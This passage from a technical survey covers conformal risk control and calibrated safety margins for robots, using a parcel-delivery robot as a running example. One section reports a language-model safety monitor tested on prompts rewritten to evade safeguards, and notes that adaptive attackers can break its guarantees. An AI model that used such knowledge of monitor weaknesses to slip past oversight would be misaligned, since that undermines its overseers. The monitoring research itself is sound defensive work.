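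Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps in the gut, where the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that a model missed. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a target of 10% and repeated this with 1,000 random splits of the data. The average loss was 9.87%, but the standard deviation between splits was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded the target.

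An operator may care more about the worst cases than about the average. Eom and Ersal (2026), in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, give extra weight to large losses, for example by limiting the average loss among the worst 5% of cases. In simulated obstacle avoidance, their controller was safer than one that relied on a wrong estimate of the uncertainty. Giving large losses extra weight requires more trials. In the 5% example, the unseen case receives a weight of 20, so meeting the same numerical target takes roughly 20 times as many.

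### When a wider margin does harm

The proof requires that harm never rises as the margin grows, which isn't always true. Suppose the parcel contains chilled medicine. With a margin of 1 g the robot breaks it, with 2 or 3 g it arrives intact, and with 4 g the robot is so slow that the medicine spoils. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, when the loss can rise as well as fall as the margin grows, the basic rule can produce an expected loss arbitrarily close to B, however low the target.

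The engineers fix this with an upper envelope, which replaces the loss at each margin with the worst loss at that margin or any wider one. The medicine trial then counts as a failure at every margin, including the two that worked, because it fails at 4 g. This restores the guarantee, but a handful of such trials would rule out every margin.

The envelope works well only if the loss almost always falls as the margin widens. In this example, the engineers could exclude margins above 3 g before looking at the calibration data, and the trial would then count as a failure only at 1 g. The method also needs a widest setting at which the loss is sure to be within the target. For the parcel robot, this could be leaving the parcel at the depot, if a parcel left there counts as unharmed.

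Newer papers explore alternatives to the envelope. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves that risk control follows from stability, meaning roughly that adding one case hardly changes the chosen setting. A falling loss is one way to get stability, but procedures without one can also be stable. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) bounds how far the risk can exceed the target when losses are bounded but do not always fall.

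### Warnings tuned on a few failures

An operator can limit the share of dangerous situations that pass without a warning, rather than the share of all deliveries that involve a violation. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023; first version presented in 2022) develops this approach for robots. A simulator predicts what will happen next, and a score such as the predicted distance to the nearest car measures how safe that looks. The engineers collect situations that were actually dangerous, rank their scores, and use the ranking to set the warning threshold.

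Only the dangerous cases count towards the sample size. If a threshold would have caught all 19 dangerous cases in a sample, the probability that it misses the next one is at most 5%. Luo and colleagues use 30 cases as their example. They tested the method on driver warnings and on a robot that grasps objects. The share of missed dangers stayed within its target, and in many set-ups fewer than 1% of safe situations set off an alarm. Using a worse score led to more false alarms but not more missed dangers. A system that always raises the alarm also misses no dangers, so a low miss rate is not evidence that the score is good.

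Luo and colleagues also explain who can rely on this guarantee. Each dangerous situation has a low chance of going unnoticed, but the misses may be correlated. This matters less to one driver, who will probably face no more than one collision, than to a company with a large fleet, where many warnings could fail together. They found no strong correlation between failures in the two real driving datasets they examined, but correlation would be a serious risk for a fleet of delivery robots whose suspensions all wear out at the same age.

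### A person who stops the flight

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, apply the same idea when nobody can write down what "unsafe" means. A person watches recordings of a drone and stops each flight that starts to look dangerous. The method then works as follows:

1. It saves the drone's state at the moment the person stopped the flight. Each unsafe flight supplies one such error state.
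2. For each error state, it measures the distance to the nearest other error state.
3. It ranks these distances and takes the k-th smallest as a radius, with k from the same formula as before.
4. During later flights, it raises an alarm whenever the drone comes within this radius of any error state.

An improved version subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms. Feldman and colleagues prove that the same error states can be used for both learning and calibration, which helps when failures are scarce. With 25 error states, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%. An ordinary classifier that needs 15 of them for training has 10 left for calibration, so the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 9.1%.

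In the first simulation, the drone had to cross a room with four obstacles that its controller had no information about, and it crashed in 52% of flights. Feldman and colleagues calibrated an alarm on 25 crashes, with a target miss rate of 10%. When the alarm went off, the drone switched to a backup controller that steered it towards a recorded safe flight. The drone then crashed in 14% of 50 test flights.

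If the backup always worked, the expected crash rate would be at most 10% of 52%, or 5.2%. The calibration covers only whether the alarm goes off, not whether the backup then prevents a crash. Across 20 repetitions with fresh data, the crash rate was close to 5.2%, which suggests that the backup usually succeeded. The backup takes over only after an alarm because the calibrated region describes where the original controller fails, and a controller that behaves differently may fail elsewhere.

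A second test used camera images from a drone flying through a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45. Over 20 random splits, each with 30 unsafe flights for calibration, the average miss rate stayed below its target for every image compression method. Simple statistical compression produced fewer false alarms than a large pre-trained image model.

Finally, a researcher reviewed 100 simulated flights through a real test room and flagged 52, for reasons such as passing too low over a table or through a ladder. Feldman and colleagues set the miss rate to 9.6%, which gives 5% when multiplied by the 52% of flights flagged, and flew the real drone 30 times. It avoided the behaviour that the reviewer had flagged, although its danger score occasionally crossed the threshold. Thirty flights are too few to confirm a rate of 5%, because even 30 perfect ones would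 be compatible with a true rate of over 9%. The guarantee also covers only what this reviewer would have stopped, so the alarm is not calibrated to catch kinds of harm that the reviewer overlooks.

### Margins around pedestrians

For a robot that moves among people, the main source of error is what the people will do next. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safety filter designed to keep the robot at least 1 m from everyone. The filter gives each action a safety value, which is uncertain because it depends on a prediction of the pedestrian's next move. The loss is the amount by which the error in this value exceeds the margin, and Gonzales and colleagues choose the margin so that the average loss is at most 0.01.

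They compared one fixed margin with an adaptive one, for which a small neural network learned to predict the calibrated margin from the positions of the robot and the pedestrian. All the tests were simulations. One had 100 head-on encounters with a single person, and the other had 500 runs through crowds simulated by a model of real pedestrians:

| Margin | Crowd: collisions | Crowd: safety limit broken | Crowd: goal reached | Head-on: collisions | Head-on: safety limit broken | Head-on: goal reached |
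|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% | 16% | 57% | 100% |
| Fixed | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% | 0% | 1% | 14% |
| Adaptive | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% | 2% | 15% | 78% |

In the head-on encounters, the fixed margin was almost perfectly safe but left the robot stuck in 86% of runs. With the adaptive margin, the robot had a few collisions but reached its goal far more often. In crowds, the robot reached its goal less often and collided more with the fixed margin than with the adaptive one, possibly because a hesitant robot spends longer in people's way. If so, a larger margin would increase harm, much as it did with the chilled medicine.

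Gonzales and colleagues report that the robot missed their 99% safety target, which they attribute to errors in the network that predicts the margin. The calibration theorem's guarantee applies to margins computed from the calibration data, but not to a network's approximations of them.

A small average loss also does not guarantee a small chance of harm. By Markov's inequality, an average excess of 0.01 guarantees only that the excess stays below 1 unit with 99% probability. The safety theorem therefore adds a further unit to the margin, which the published algorithm appears to omit. If the parcel robot's average excess were 0.01 g, the operator would need to add 1 g to be 99% sure of staying within the limit. An operator who wants to limit the number of violations should calibrate on a yes-or-no loss from the start. The theorem also covers only one time step, and a head-on run has 80.

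### Correcting the threshold after each error

Calibration before release relies on later deliveries resembling the trials. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop that assumption for systems that learn after each prediction whether it was wrong. The self-tuning rule that Wang and colleagues use moves the margin directly. Adaptive conformal inference instead moves the risk level at which the robot reads its margin off the ranked errors:

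αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 5% and γ = 0.005, a violation lowers αₜ by 0.00475, which selects a larger error as the margin. A safe delivery raises αₜ by 0.00025.

The proof takes only a few lines. If αₜ falls below 0, the margin becomes infinite, no violation can occur, and αₜ rises again. If it goes above 1, a violation is certain and αₜ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. But αₜ is also its starting value plus γ times the sum of all the differences α − errₜ, so that sum has to stay bounded as well. Dividing by the number of deliveries T gives:

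|violation rate − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(γT)

This holds for any sequence of events. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock volatility with a 90% target. They show four examples, which they chose because a fixed level failed on them. The adaptive method stayed close to 90% in all four, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

However, the guarantee is slow to take effect. With the parcel robot's settings and a starting level of 5%, the bound after T deliveries is 191/T, so guaranteeing a violation rate within one percentage point of the target takes 19,100 deliveries. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the ordinary one because it covers only the average over the whole stream. For example, a robot that repeatedly refused 19 deliveries and then broke the twentieth parcel would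 meet a 5% target exactly.

Adjusting the margin also doesn't improve the predictions. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler, 2026) compared methods on simulated data with two abrupt changes and a 90% coverage target. When the prediction model gave old and new data equal weight, favouring recent errors in the ranking brought coverage to 89.1%, but the intervals were 72% wider than those of a computationally demanding benchmark method. When the model also gave old data less weight, coverage was 90.3% and the intervals were about as narrow as the benchmark's. A simple rule much like Wang and colleagues' reached only 87.6%, even with this second model, because it adjusts the margin in small steps. On two years of daily bicycle rentals it reached 77.3%, because the series was too short for it to catch up. All these methods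 received the true outcome after every prediction.

Without harm reports, the proof's claim that αₜ cannot leave its range no longer holds. If the robot's software records every delivery as safe, the margin shrinks as the self-tuning margin did, and αₜ reaches 1 after 3,800 deliveries. Violations are then certain. In the original proof they would push αₜ back down, but here αₜ keeps rising because nobody reports them.

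Engineers can freeze αₜ when they remove the sensors, but they then rely on ordinary calibration and its assumptions. The alternative is to collect some labels after release, as Skalse and colleagues do when they learn thresholds from occasional queries.

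## Keeping a small supply of feedback

When the parcel robot's suspension is worn, its 1.64 g margin fails on 26% of deliveries, and the operator may never find out. Some researchers conclude that no fixed margin is enough, and that an agent should sometimes give up a piece of work to check whether its margin still holds.

For the parcel robot, such a query could have a courier take the customer's parcel while the robot drives the same route with a test parcel that carries a sensor. The engineers then get one true shock to compare with the prediction. Nine of these measurements would usually reveal a 1 g shift, because the average of nine errors has a standard deviation of a third of a g. With one query per hundred deliveries, collecting them takes about 900 deliveries, and the robot causes about 230 violations in the meantime, compared with about 21 if one delivery in ten is a query.

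### Why a few questions can be too few

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies agents whose mistakes may be irreparable. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the chance of getting through the round without a catastrophe. The agent never sees the payoffs, so the mentor's answers are its only feedback. Its chance of surviving all T rounds is the product of the payoffs, and its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. As T grows, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks should fall to zero.

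The agent can reuse an answer because of an assumption called local generalisation:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here μ is the payoff, π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L is a constant. So the mentor's action at one kerb is nearly as safe at a similar kerb.

Even so, Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's rate of asking falls to zero, there are tasks in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They construct such a task as follows:

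1. The situations are random points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into equal sections.
2. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges.
3. Because the risk vanishes at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. An answer about one section therefore reveals nothing about the others.
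4. The number of sections grows faster than the number of queries but more slowly than the number of rounds. Most sections never get a query, yet the agent visits each of them many times.

Suppose there are a million rounds, 1,000 queries and 10,000 sections, and L is 1. At least 9,000 sections get no query, and the agent guesses wrong there about half the time. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000. The agent would do no better if it knew L and every future situation in advance.

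### A mentor whose rule can be learned

The task is hard because the mentor's choices follow no pattern. Agents can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations to which the class can assign every possible combination of two actions. For example, the mentor might cross every kerb below a certain height and avoid the rest. This class of rules has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule avoids a low kerb and crosses a higher one. If the mentor crosses an 8 cm kerb, the agent knows that the mentor would also cross any lower kerb. In the impossible task, the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

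The positive result requires either that the class of candidate rules has a finite VC dimension and situations are not too concentrated in any small region, or that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes even an adversary can force a good learner to make. The algorithm has two parts. The first gives each candidate rule a weight, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weight of rules that disagree with the answer. The second asks for help whenever the agent is about to take an action that the mentor has not shown it in any similar situation. The first part limits the number of mistakes, and the second limits the risk from each one. Together they make both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero as T grows.

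*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also seek reward and whose actions determine which situations they meet next. It illustrates the difficulty with two actions, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). Some earlier definitions of regret measure an agent's choices only in the situations it reaches. An agent in Hell then adds no further regret, because all its remaining options are equally bad. The paper instead compares the total reward the agent earns with the total the mentor would earn acting separately from the same start.

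The proof begins with a learner that sees the right answer after every round. Showing it only a random share of the answers adds a limited number of mistakes, and asking for help in unfamiliar situations makes those mistakes less dangerous. The last step shows that any algorithm with a general guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. With rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall over T rounds is at most (T + 1) times the bound on the total extra risk. This works because the agent never observes payoffs, so the guarantee against catastrophe holds for every suitable payoff function at once, including ones that measure how far the agent's next situation is likely to differ from the mentor's.

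The rate of asking falls very slowly if it takes many numbers to describe a situation. With n numbers, the rate over T rounds is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the rate over a million rounds is 3% if n is 1, 10% if n is 2, and 53% if n is 10. Reducing the last figure to 10% would take 10²² rounds. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, although starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of queries. The parcel robot has such data from its tests.

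The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and a mentor whose policy never changes. If the suspension wears out, the right speed for a familiar kerb changes even though the kerb looks the same, so the theorem no longer applies.

### Acting or asking in each round

Skalse and colleagues assume no pattern in the data, and their system learns the correct answer only when it asks instead of acting. Other methods get more feedback. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), for example, the learner finds out after each prediction whether its set of possible answers contained the true one.

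Skalse and colleagues choose among thresholds for prediction sets, but the method can also choose among margins. Suppose the parcel robot has 11 options, from 0 to 10 g in steps of 1 g. At 10 g it stays where it is, which counts as safe. The method then works as follows:

1. With probability ε, the robot makes a query. The measured error shows which of the 11 margins would have held, including any that the robot has never used.
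2. Each margin m gets a reward. The reward is 0 if the margin would have failed and 1 − (m/10)(1 − β) if it would have held, so narrower margins earn more. With β set to 0.95, a margin of 3 g that holds earns 0.985, and one of 10 g earns 0.95.
3. After a query, the robot adds 1 − (1 − reward)/ε to each margin's score. After an ordinary delivery, it adds 1 to every score.
4. For each ordinary delivery, the robot picks a margin at random, with probability proportional to exp(η × score). The learning rate η determines how strongly it favours high scores.

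The third step makes the scores unbiased. If R is the reward that a margin would have earned in a round, the average addition to its score is:

(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × (1 − (1 − R)/ε) = R

For example, with ε at 10%, a margin that always fails loses 9 points in each round with a query and gains 1 point in each round without one. The average is 0, which matches its reward.

Unlike with the self-tuning margin, a missing report doesn't make the robot less cautious, because an ordinary delivery raises every score by the same amount.

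With the errors measured in testing and β at 0.95, the best of the 11 margins is 3 g, which fails on 0.13% of deliveries, so β is not the share of deliveries on which the chosen margin will hold. If worn suspension adds 1 g to every shock, the best margin becomes 4 g.

Skalse and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/3). The robot therefore asks in 10% of rounds if it plans for 1,000 rounds, and in 1% if it plans for a million. The number of queries still rises, from 100 to 10,000. With K thresholds and a suitable η, the bounds are:

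expected regret ≤ T^(2/3) × (2√(ln K) + 1)

expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln K) + 1)/T^(1/3)

Regret is the reward lost compared with always using the best single threshold. Coverage is the share of all rounds in which the system acted and its threshold held, so every query counts as a failure. No method can make worst-case regret grow more slowly than T^(2/3) in this setting, unless β is 1 and the widest margin is always best.

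For the parcel robot, the guaranteed coverage is 54% over 1,000 rounds and 91% over a million. Even over a million rounds, the bound allows violations in about 8% of rounds, after setting aside the 1% spent on queries, so a robot with a 5% risk target could not rely on this bound alone.

### Changed images and disguised requests

The method did better in experiments than the bounds require. Skalse and colleagues trained image classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another, such as the same kinds of picture with added distortions. Coverage was always above both the bound and the accuracy of the classifier alone. In one test, the data changed from 10,000 clean images to 20,000 distorted ones, and the method recovered quickly while using labels for about 3% of images.

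Coverage was often higher than necessary, which made the prediction sets larger. An adaptive version estimates past coverage from the queries and adjusts β. If the target is 90% and coverage so far is 96%, it sets β to 84% for the next period of the same length. This brought coverage closer to the target, although nothing guarantees it will settle there.

Skalse and colleagues also tested the method as a safety monitor for language models. A small classifier sorted prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. It was trained only on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 79% on ordinary prompts to 59% on prompts rewritten to evade safeguards. The monitor requested the true class of about 5% of prompts. On the rewritten prompts, with β at 0.75 and 64 thresholds, its prediction sets contained an average of 3 of the 14 classes. Coverage was 72%, or 76% if queries are not counted as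 failures, and the bound guaranteed only about 48%. With 8 thresholds, coverage rose to 78%, but the average set contained almost six classes. Adaptive conformal inference, which received every label, achieved the same coverage with somewhat smaller sets.

### When to ask, and what a query is worth

Skalse and colleagues show why the robot cannot improve the worst-case bound by asking mainly on cobblestones, where it makes larger errors, instead of at random. The bound contains the sum of 1/q over all rounds, where q is the chance of asking in a given round, because an answer from a rarely checked round stands for many unchecked ones. For a fixed number of queries, this sum is smallest when q is the same in every round. With 100 queries over 1,000 rounds, a constant rate of 10% gives a sum of 10,000. Asking in 15% of rounds on one half of the route and 5% on the other gives 13,333.

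In the worst case, failures happen where the robot seldom checks. For example, worn suspension also affects the robot on smooth paving, but a robot that asks for feedback only on cobblestones would never check there. Well-timed queries may help if the data have a pattern. Plaut and colleagues assume such a pattern, so their agent asks in unfamiliar situations, but it also asks at random.

The earlier loss formula, which counts 1 unit for each g of margin and 20 for each g of excess shock, gives a rough estimate of a query's value. With worn suspension and a margin of 1.64 g, the robot loses about 4.8 units per delivery. Widening the margin to 2.64 g reduces this to 3.1, so knowing about the wear saves about 1.7 units per delivery. At one query per hundred deliveries, querying reduces total loss while the suspension is worn if each query adds less than about 170 units. If the suspension is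 worn for only a tenth of the robot's working life, the limit is about 17.

Skalse and colleagues assign zero reward to both queries and violations. But the loss from a query may be much smaller, as when the query is a courier's trip and the violation is a broken vase. If the loss from a query is an eighth of the loss from a violation, the query rate that minimises the regret bound is four times as high as when the losses are equal.

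### When the right answer changes

A random check can reveal a change that the agent has no reason to suspect. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) study robots that learn by copying a person who sometimes corrects them. The robot predicts a range of actions that should contain the person's choice. It adjusts the range only when the person corrects it, using the rule described earlier for occasional feedback, and asks for help if the range becomes too wide.

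Zhao and colleagues prove that the long-run error rate approaches its target even when feedback is intermittent. This can hold only on average over the random arrival of feedback, since a robot that happened to receive none would learn nothing. They also note that real deployments are finite, so we can infer little about any one of them from a long-run guarantee.

In a simulation, a robot learned where an expert wanted a cup. The expert intervened at random on 20% of steps, and the robot could ask for more help. When the expert began to prefer a different place, the share of steps with expert feedback rose from about 20% to about 60%. For a second robot, which relied partly on disagreement within an ensemble, the share stayed near 30%. The expert's action fell outside the first robot's predicted range up to 40% of the time, and outside the second robot's up to 100% of the time.

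The room looked the same after the expert changed their mind, so there was little to make the ensemble's predictions disagree. When Zhao and colleagues changed the robot's starting position instead, the two methods performed about equally well. They also tested a real robot arm that learned to wipe a whiteboard from a person who switched from straight strokes to a zigzag. After the switch, the arm requested much more help and learned a clearer zigzag when it used the calibrated range than when it used disagreement. Both experiments had far more feedback than the 1% in the earlier example, and Zhao and colleagues assume that the person always answers when asked.

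### Wrong, late and missing answers

An agent that learns from a person can also learn that person's mistakes. The guarantees against catastrophe are relative to the agent's mentor, so they offer little protection if the mentor is unsafe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

Consistent mistakes are easier to correct. The method in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) learns how to correct each expert's answers while it learns which answers are worth buying. Its regret bound includes both poor purchases and the errors made while learning the corrections. However, it assumes that the best correction for each expert follows a fixed rule. A reviewer who always underestimates shocks by 1 g would fit this assumption, but one whose standards drift would not.

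Irregular mistakes in feedback do more damage when the robot rarely asks for it. Wang and colleagues measure the quality of feedback by the number of false reports. If the robot asks in 1% of rounds, each answer stands for 100 deliveries, so one false answer can distort the scores as much as 100 false reports under constant feedback.

Late answers are manageable if the delay has a known limit. If no answer takes more than n rounds, Skalse and colleagues run n copies of their method in rotation, so that each copy has its answer before its next turn. This multiplies the regret bound by n^(1/3). Suppose a robot makes a million deliveries and sensor readings can arrive up to 1,000 deliveries late. Each copy then handles 1,000 deliveries, so the robot has to ask in 10% of rounds instead of 1%. Coverage could fall as much as 41 percentage points below β, instead of 4.

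A single run can still fall below a guaranteed average, so Skalse and colleagues prove a second bound that holds with any chosen level of confidence. For the parcel robot's 11 margins and a million rounds, it guarantees coverage of about 83% with 95% confidence, compared with the 91% guaranteed on average, but for 1,000 rounds it guarantees nothing. If a single violation would be irreparable, the operator needs a limit on the total chance of harm, as in the work with mentors, which requires stronger assumptions.

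The bounds also assume that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance. They hold even if an attacker knows the classifier and the algorithm, but not if the attacker chooses each new prompt after seeing how the monitor handled the last one, as real attackers often can.

Some harms have no reliable label even when the agent asks for one. In the language-model experiment, Skalse and colleagues left out prompts in the dataset's "others" category because these had no consistent risk label. A deployed monitor would still receive such prompts. The parcel robot has a similar problem. A sensor in a test parcel can measure a shock, but not whether that shock would have cracked a customer's antique clock. A mentor could make the label unnecessary by showing the robot a safe speed, but only if the mentor knows what the clock can withstand.

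## Does a calibrated margin survive a change in behaviour or surroundings?

Later deliveries may differ from the calibration trials because the robot or the streets have changed. The engineers might install a new policy that takes kerbs faster, or the city might lay cobbles while the robot's policy stays the same. The engineers can calculate how a new policy changes the mix of actions, because they know how likely the old and new policies are to choose each action in a given situation. They don't have corresponding probabilities for the streets, so they have to estimate or assume them.

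Without harm reports, a change of policy is easier to handle than a change in surroundings. The old sensor readings can show how much damage a new policy would do, as long as the old policy sometimes took the same actions on the same kinds of street.

### Capping the departure from a safe policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, build a method on this idea. They start with a reference policy π₀, whose expected loss is already at or below the risk target α, and a new policy π₁ that performs better but may not be safe. To estimate the new policy's harm from old records, they weight each recorded loss by a ratio of probabilities:

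expected loss under π₁ = average under π₀ of [π₁(a|x)/π₀(a|x) × loss]

Here x is the situation and a is the action. If the new policy takes an action eight times as often as the old one, each record of that action counts eight times.

The engineers could estimate the risk of many policies this way and deploy the boldest one that looks safe. But some would look safe only because of lucky errors, like the best-looking of ten ways to cross a kerb. Prinster and colleagues instead calibrate the choice of policy itself. They consider only policies that lie between the old one and the new one:

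π_β(a|x) is proportional to min(π₁(a|x), β × π₀(a|x))

The number β caps the ratio of new to old probability. A very small cap gives the reference policy, and a very large one gives the new policy. The method finds the cap as follows:

1. It starts with the smallest cap.
2. It weights each calibration case by the probability of its action under the capped policy, divided by the probability under the policy that produced the case.
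3. It adds an imaginary case with the worst possible loss, B, and the largest weight that any action could have.
4. If the weighted average loss is at most α, it raises the cap and tries again. It stops at the first cap that fails and keeps the last one that passed.
5. In operation, the robot draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability min(1, βπ₀/π₁). If it rejects the action, it draws again.

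Searching from cautious caps to bold ones matters because the estimated loss may not rise steadily with the cap. A bold cap could pass by luck when more cautious ones fail, and this search would stop before reaching it.

### An example with two actions

Suppose the parcel robot can cross a kerb slowly or fast. Slow crossings never cause a violation, and fast ones cause one 20% of the time. The reference policy goes fast on 10% of crossings, which gives a violation rate of 2%. The new policy goes fast on 80%, which gives 16%. If the engineers knew these rates, they could meet a target of 5% by letting the robot go fast on 25% of crossings.

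The only available data are test records from the reference policy. The table compares a set of 1,000 records (100 fast crossings with 20 violations) with a set of 100 (10 fast crossings with 2 violations).

| Cap β | Share of fast crossings | True violation rate | Estimate from 1,000 records | Estimate from 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 10% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| 0.4 | 17% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 4.9% |
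| 0.6 | 23% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 6.8% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 8.3% |
| 8 | 80% | 16.0% | 16.7% | 22.2% |

With a fine grid of caps and 1,000 records, the search stops at about 0.63, and the robot goes fast on 24% of crossings. With 100 records, the search stops at 0.41, and the robot goes fast on 17%. The imaginary worst case raises the estimates above the true rates, and it counts for more in a small sample.

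At a cap of 0.63, the robot accepts every slow proposal from the new policy and about 8% of the fast ones, so it needs about four draws per crossing. Drawing from the reference policy with a matching acceptance rule gives the same result in about 2.4 draws and is usually more efficient when the cap is low.

### What the guarantee requires

The theorem states that:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

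The stability term ε is the expected relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration case replaces another. If α is 5%, B is 1 and ε is 2%, the expected loss is at most 6.9%. In the example, changing one harmless fast crossing to a violation lowers the cap from 0.41 to 0.29 with 100 records, but only from 0.63 to 0.59 with 1,000. More records therefore tighten both the guarantee and the estimate.

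The proof also requires the policy to change smoothly with the cap. The method ensures this because changing the cap by a factor of 1.1 never changes an action's probability by more than that factor. However, the theorem assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute when the records come from several past policies. Prinster and colleagues treat those policies as a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples, so their experiments test an approximation.

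The guarantee holds only on average over situations, and only if those situations occur as often as before. This is a strong assumption for a moving robot, because crossing one kerb fast may change how it arrives at the next. The engineers could treat a whole delivery as one action, but then the ratios multiply. If a new policy makes each of 20 choices 1.2 times as likely, it makes the whole sequence 38 times as likely, and a few recorded deliveries receive most of the weight in the estimate. The cap also gives zero probability to anything the reference policy never does, so a robot under the cap cannot try anything new.

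### Experiments with controlled policies

The medical question-answering experiment tests the cautious-to-bold search without a policy cap. One language model answered medical questions, another split the answers into separate claims, and a filter removed claims below a confidence threshold. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. That share can rise with the threshold, because a stricter filter may remove true claims faster than false ones.

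Prinster and colleagues apply the upper envelope described earlier to the average loss over all trials, which is less cautious than applying it to each trial's loss. For targets from 0.5% to 10%, the average share of false claims over 25 random splits stayed at or below the target. The filter kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods. The supporting theorem assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the threshold, but this loss jumps whenever the threshold passes a claim's score, so the result is better read as a measurement of the filter's performance than as a demonstration of the guarantee.

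The active-learning experiment does use the cap. A model chose which records to learn from in three datasets, which covered robot-arm motion, aerofoil noise and healthcare use. It favoured records for which its predictions were uncertain, and the researchers had made unusual records more likely to break a constraint. With a risk target of 20%, the method kept violations at the target while prediction error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without control.

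In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, a simplified version of protein design. Sequences containing certain neighbouring pairs of symbols were infeasible and received no useful score. The researchers scored the proposals after each round and trained the model further. The infeasible share soon passed 80% without control, but followed the chosen target with it. Targets above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no control.

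The likely reason is that infeasible proposals waste evaluations. If 80% of 100 proposals are infeasible, the model gets 20 useful scores; if 60% are, it gets 40. In the active-learning experiment, infeasible records also had noisier labels, so avoiding them may have improved the data. The result shows that some control can improve performance, but a 60% target still allows most attempts to fail, so it doesn't show that a limit of 1% or 5% would also help.

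A further test on a synthetic optimisation problem used a target violation rate of 40%. An existing method exceeded that rate at all three settings tested. Adding the cap kept violations well below 40%, with similar or slightly better rewards.

The active-learning and sequence experiments collected new labels in every round, which the parcel robot could not do after release. Its engineers could still compare each new policy with the original test records, as long as they had not trained the policy on those records. As the policy moved further from the reference policy, fewer of the records would match what the robot now does, and the cap would limit further departures.

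### When the margin changes the behaviour it was calibrated on

Adding a margin itself changes an agent's behaviour. Feldman and colleagues gave their drone a backup controller, which cut crashes from 52% to 14% of simulated flights. They also tried having the original controller treat the calibrated danger region as an obstacle at all times. The drone then crashed in 32% of 50 flights, or 30% with a softer penalty for entering the region. It now hit the corners of the real obstacles, just outside the calibrated region. With a safety critic that took over when predicted risk was high, the drone crashed in 50% of flights, compared with 52% without protection.

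People may also respond to a more cautious robot. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, consider engineers who collect calibration data with a robot that keeps no margin, then add the margin the data require. Other agents see the robot behave differently and change their own movements, so the prediction errors measured during calibration no longer apply. Binny and Dixit recalibrate under each new margin until the margin stops changing. They prove that this process converges if any change in the margin causes a smaller change in the next one. If each change is half the last, a margin that starts 1 m off is about 3 cm off after five rounds.

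In simulations with two or three agents, the method in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. Its guarantee applies to the final margin, and the paper notes that convergence of the iterative calibration does not establish coverage after every update.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, provide a guarantee for each round by adding an allowance for people's reactions:

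next radius = calibrated radius + (sensitivity × change in the robot's plan)

Suppose a car first allows 2 m around a pedestrian's predicted path, and the recorded paths show that 1.2 m would have been enough. If each unit of change in the car's controls can move the pedestrian by at most 0.5 m, and the new plan changes the controls by 0.4 units, the car adds 0.2 m to the 1.2 m and next allows 1.4 m. The 0.5 m figure comes from assumed limits on how strongly people can react, and the guarantee fails if those limits are too low. Certifying a 5% risk with 95% confidence by this method takes at least 600 new runs per round. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar offset each time the controller changes.

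These methods need records of how people moved, but not reports of harm. A delivery robot could collect such records with its cameras after deployment.

### Reweighting the trials when situations change

Ryan Tibshirani and collaborators extended conformal prediction to covariate shift in 2019 by weighting each calibration case by the new frequency of its situation divided by the old one. The margin m is then the smallest for which:

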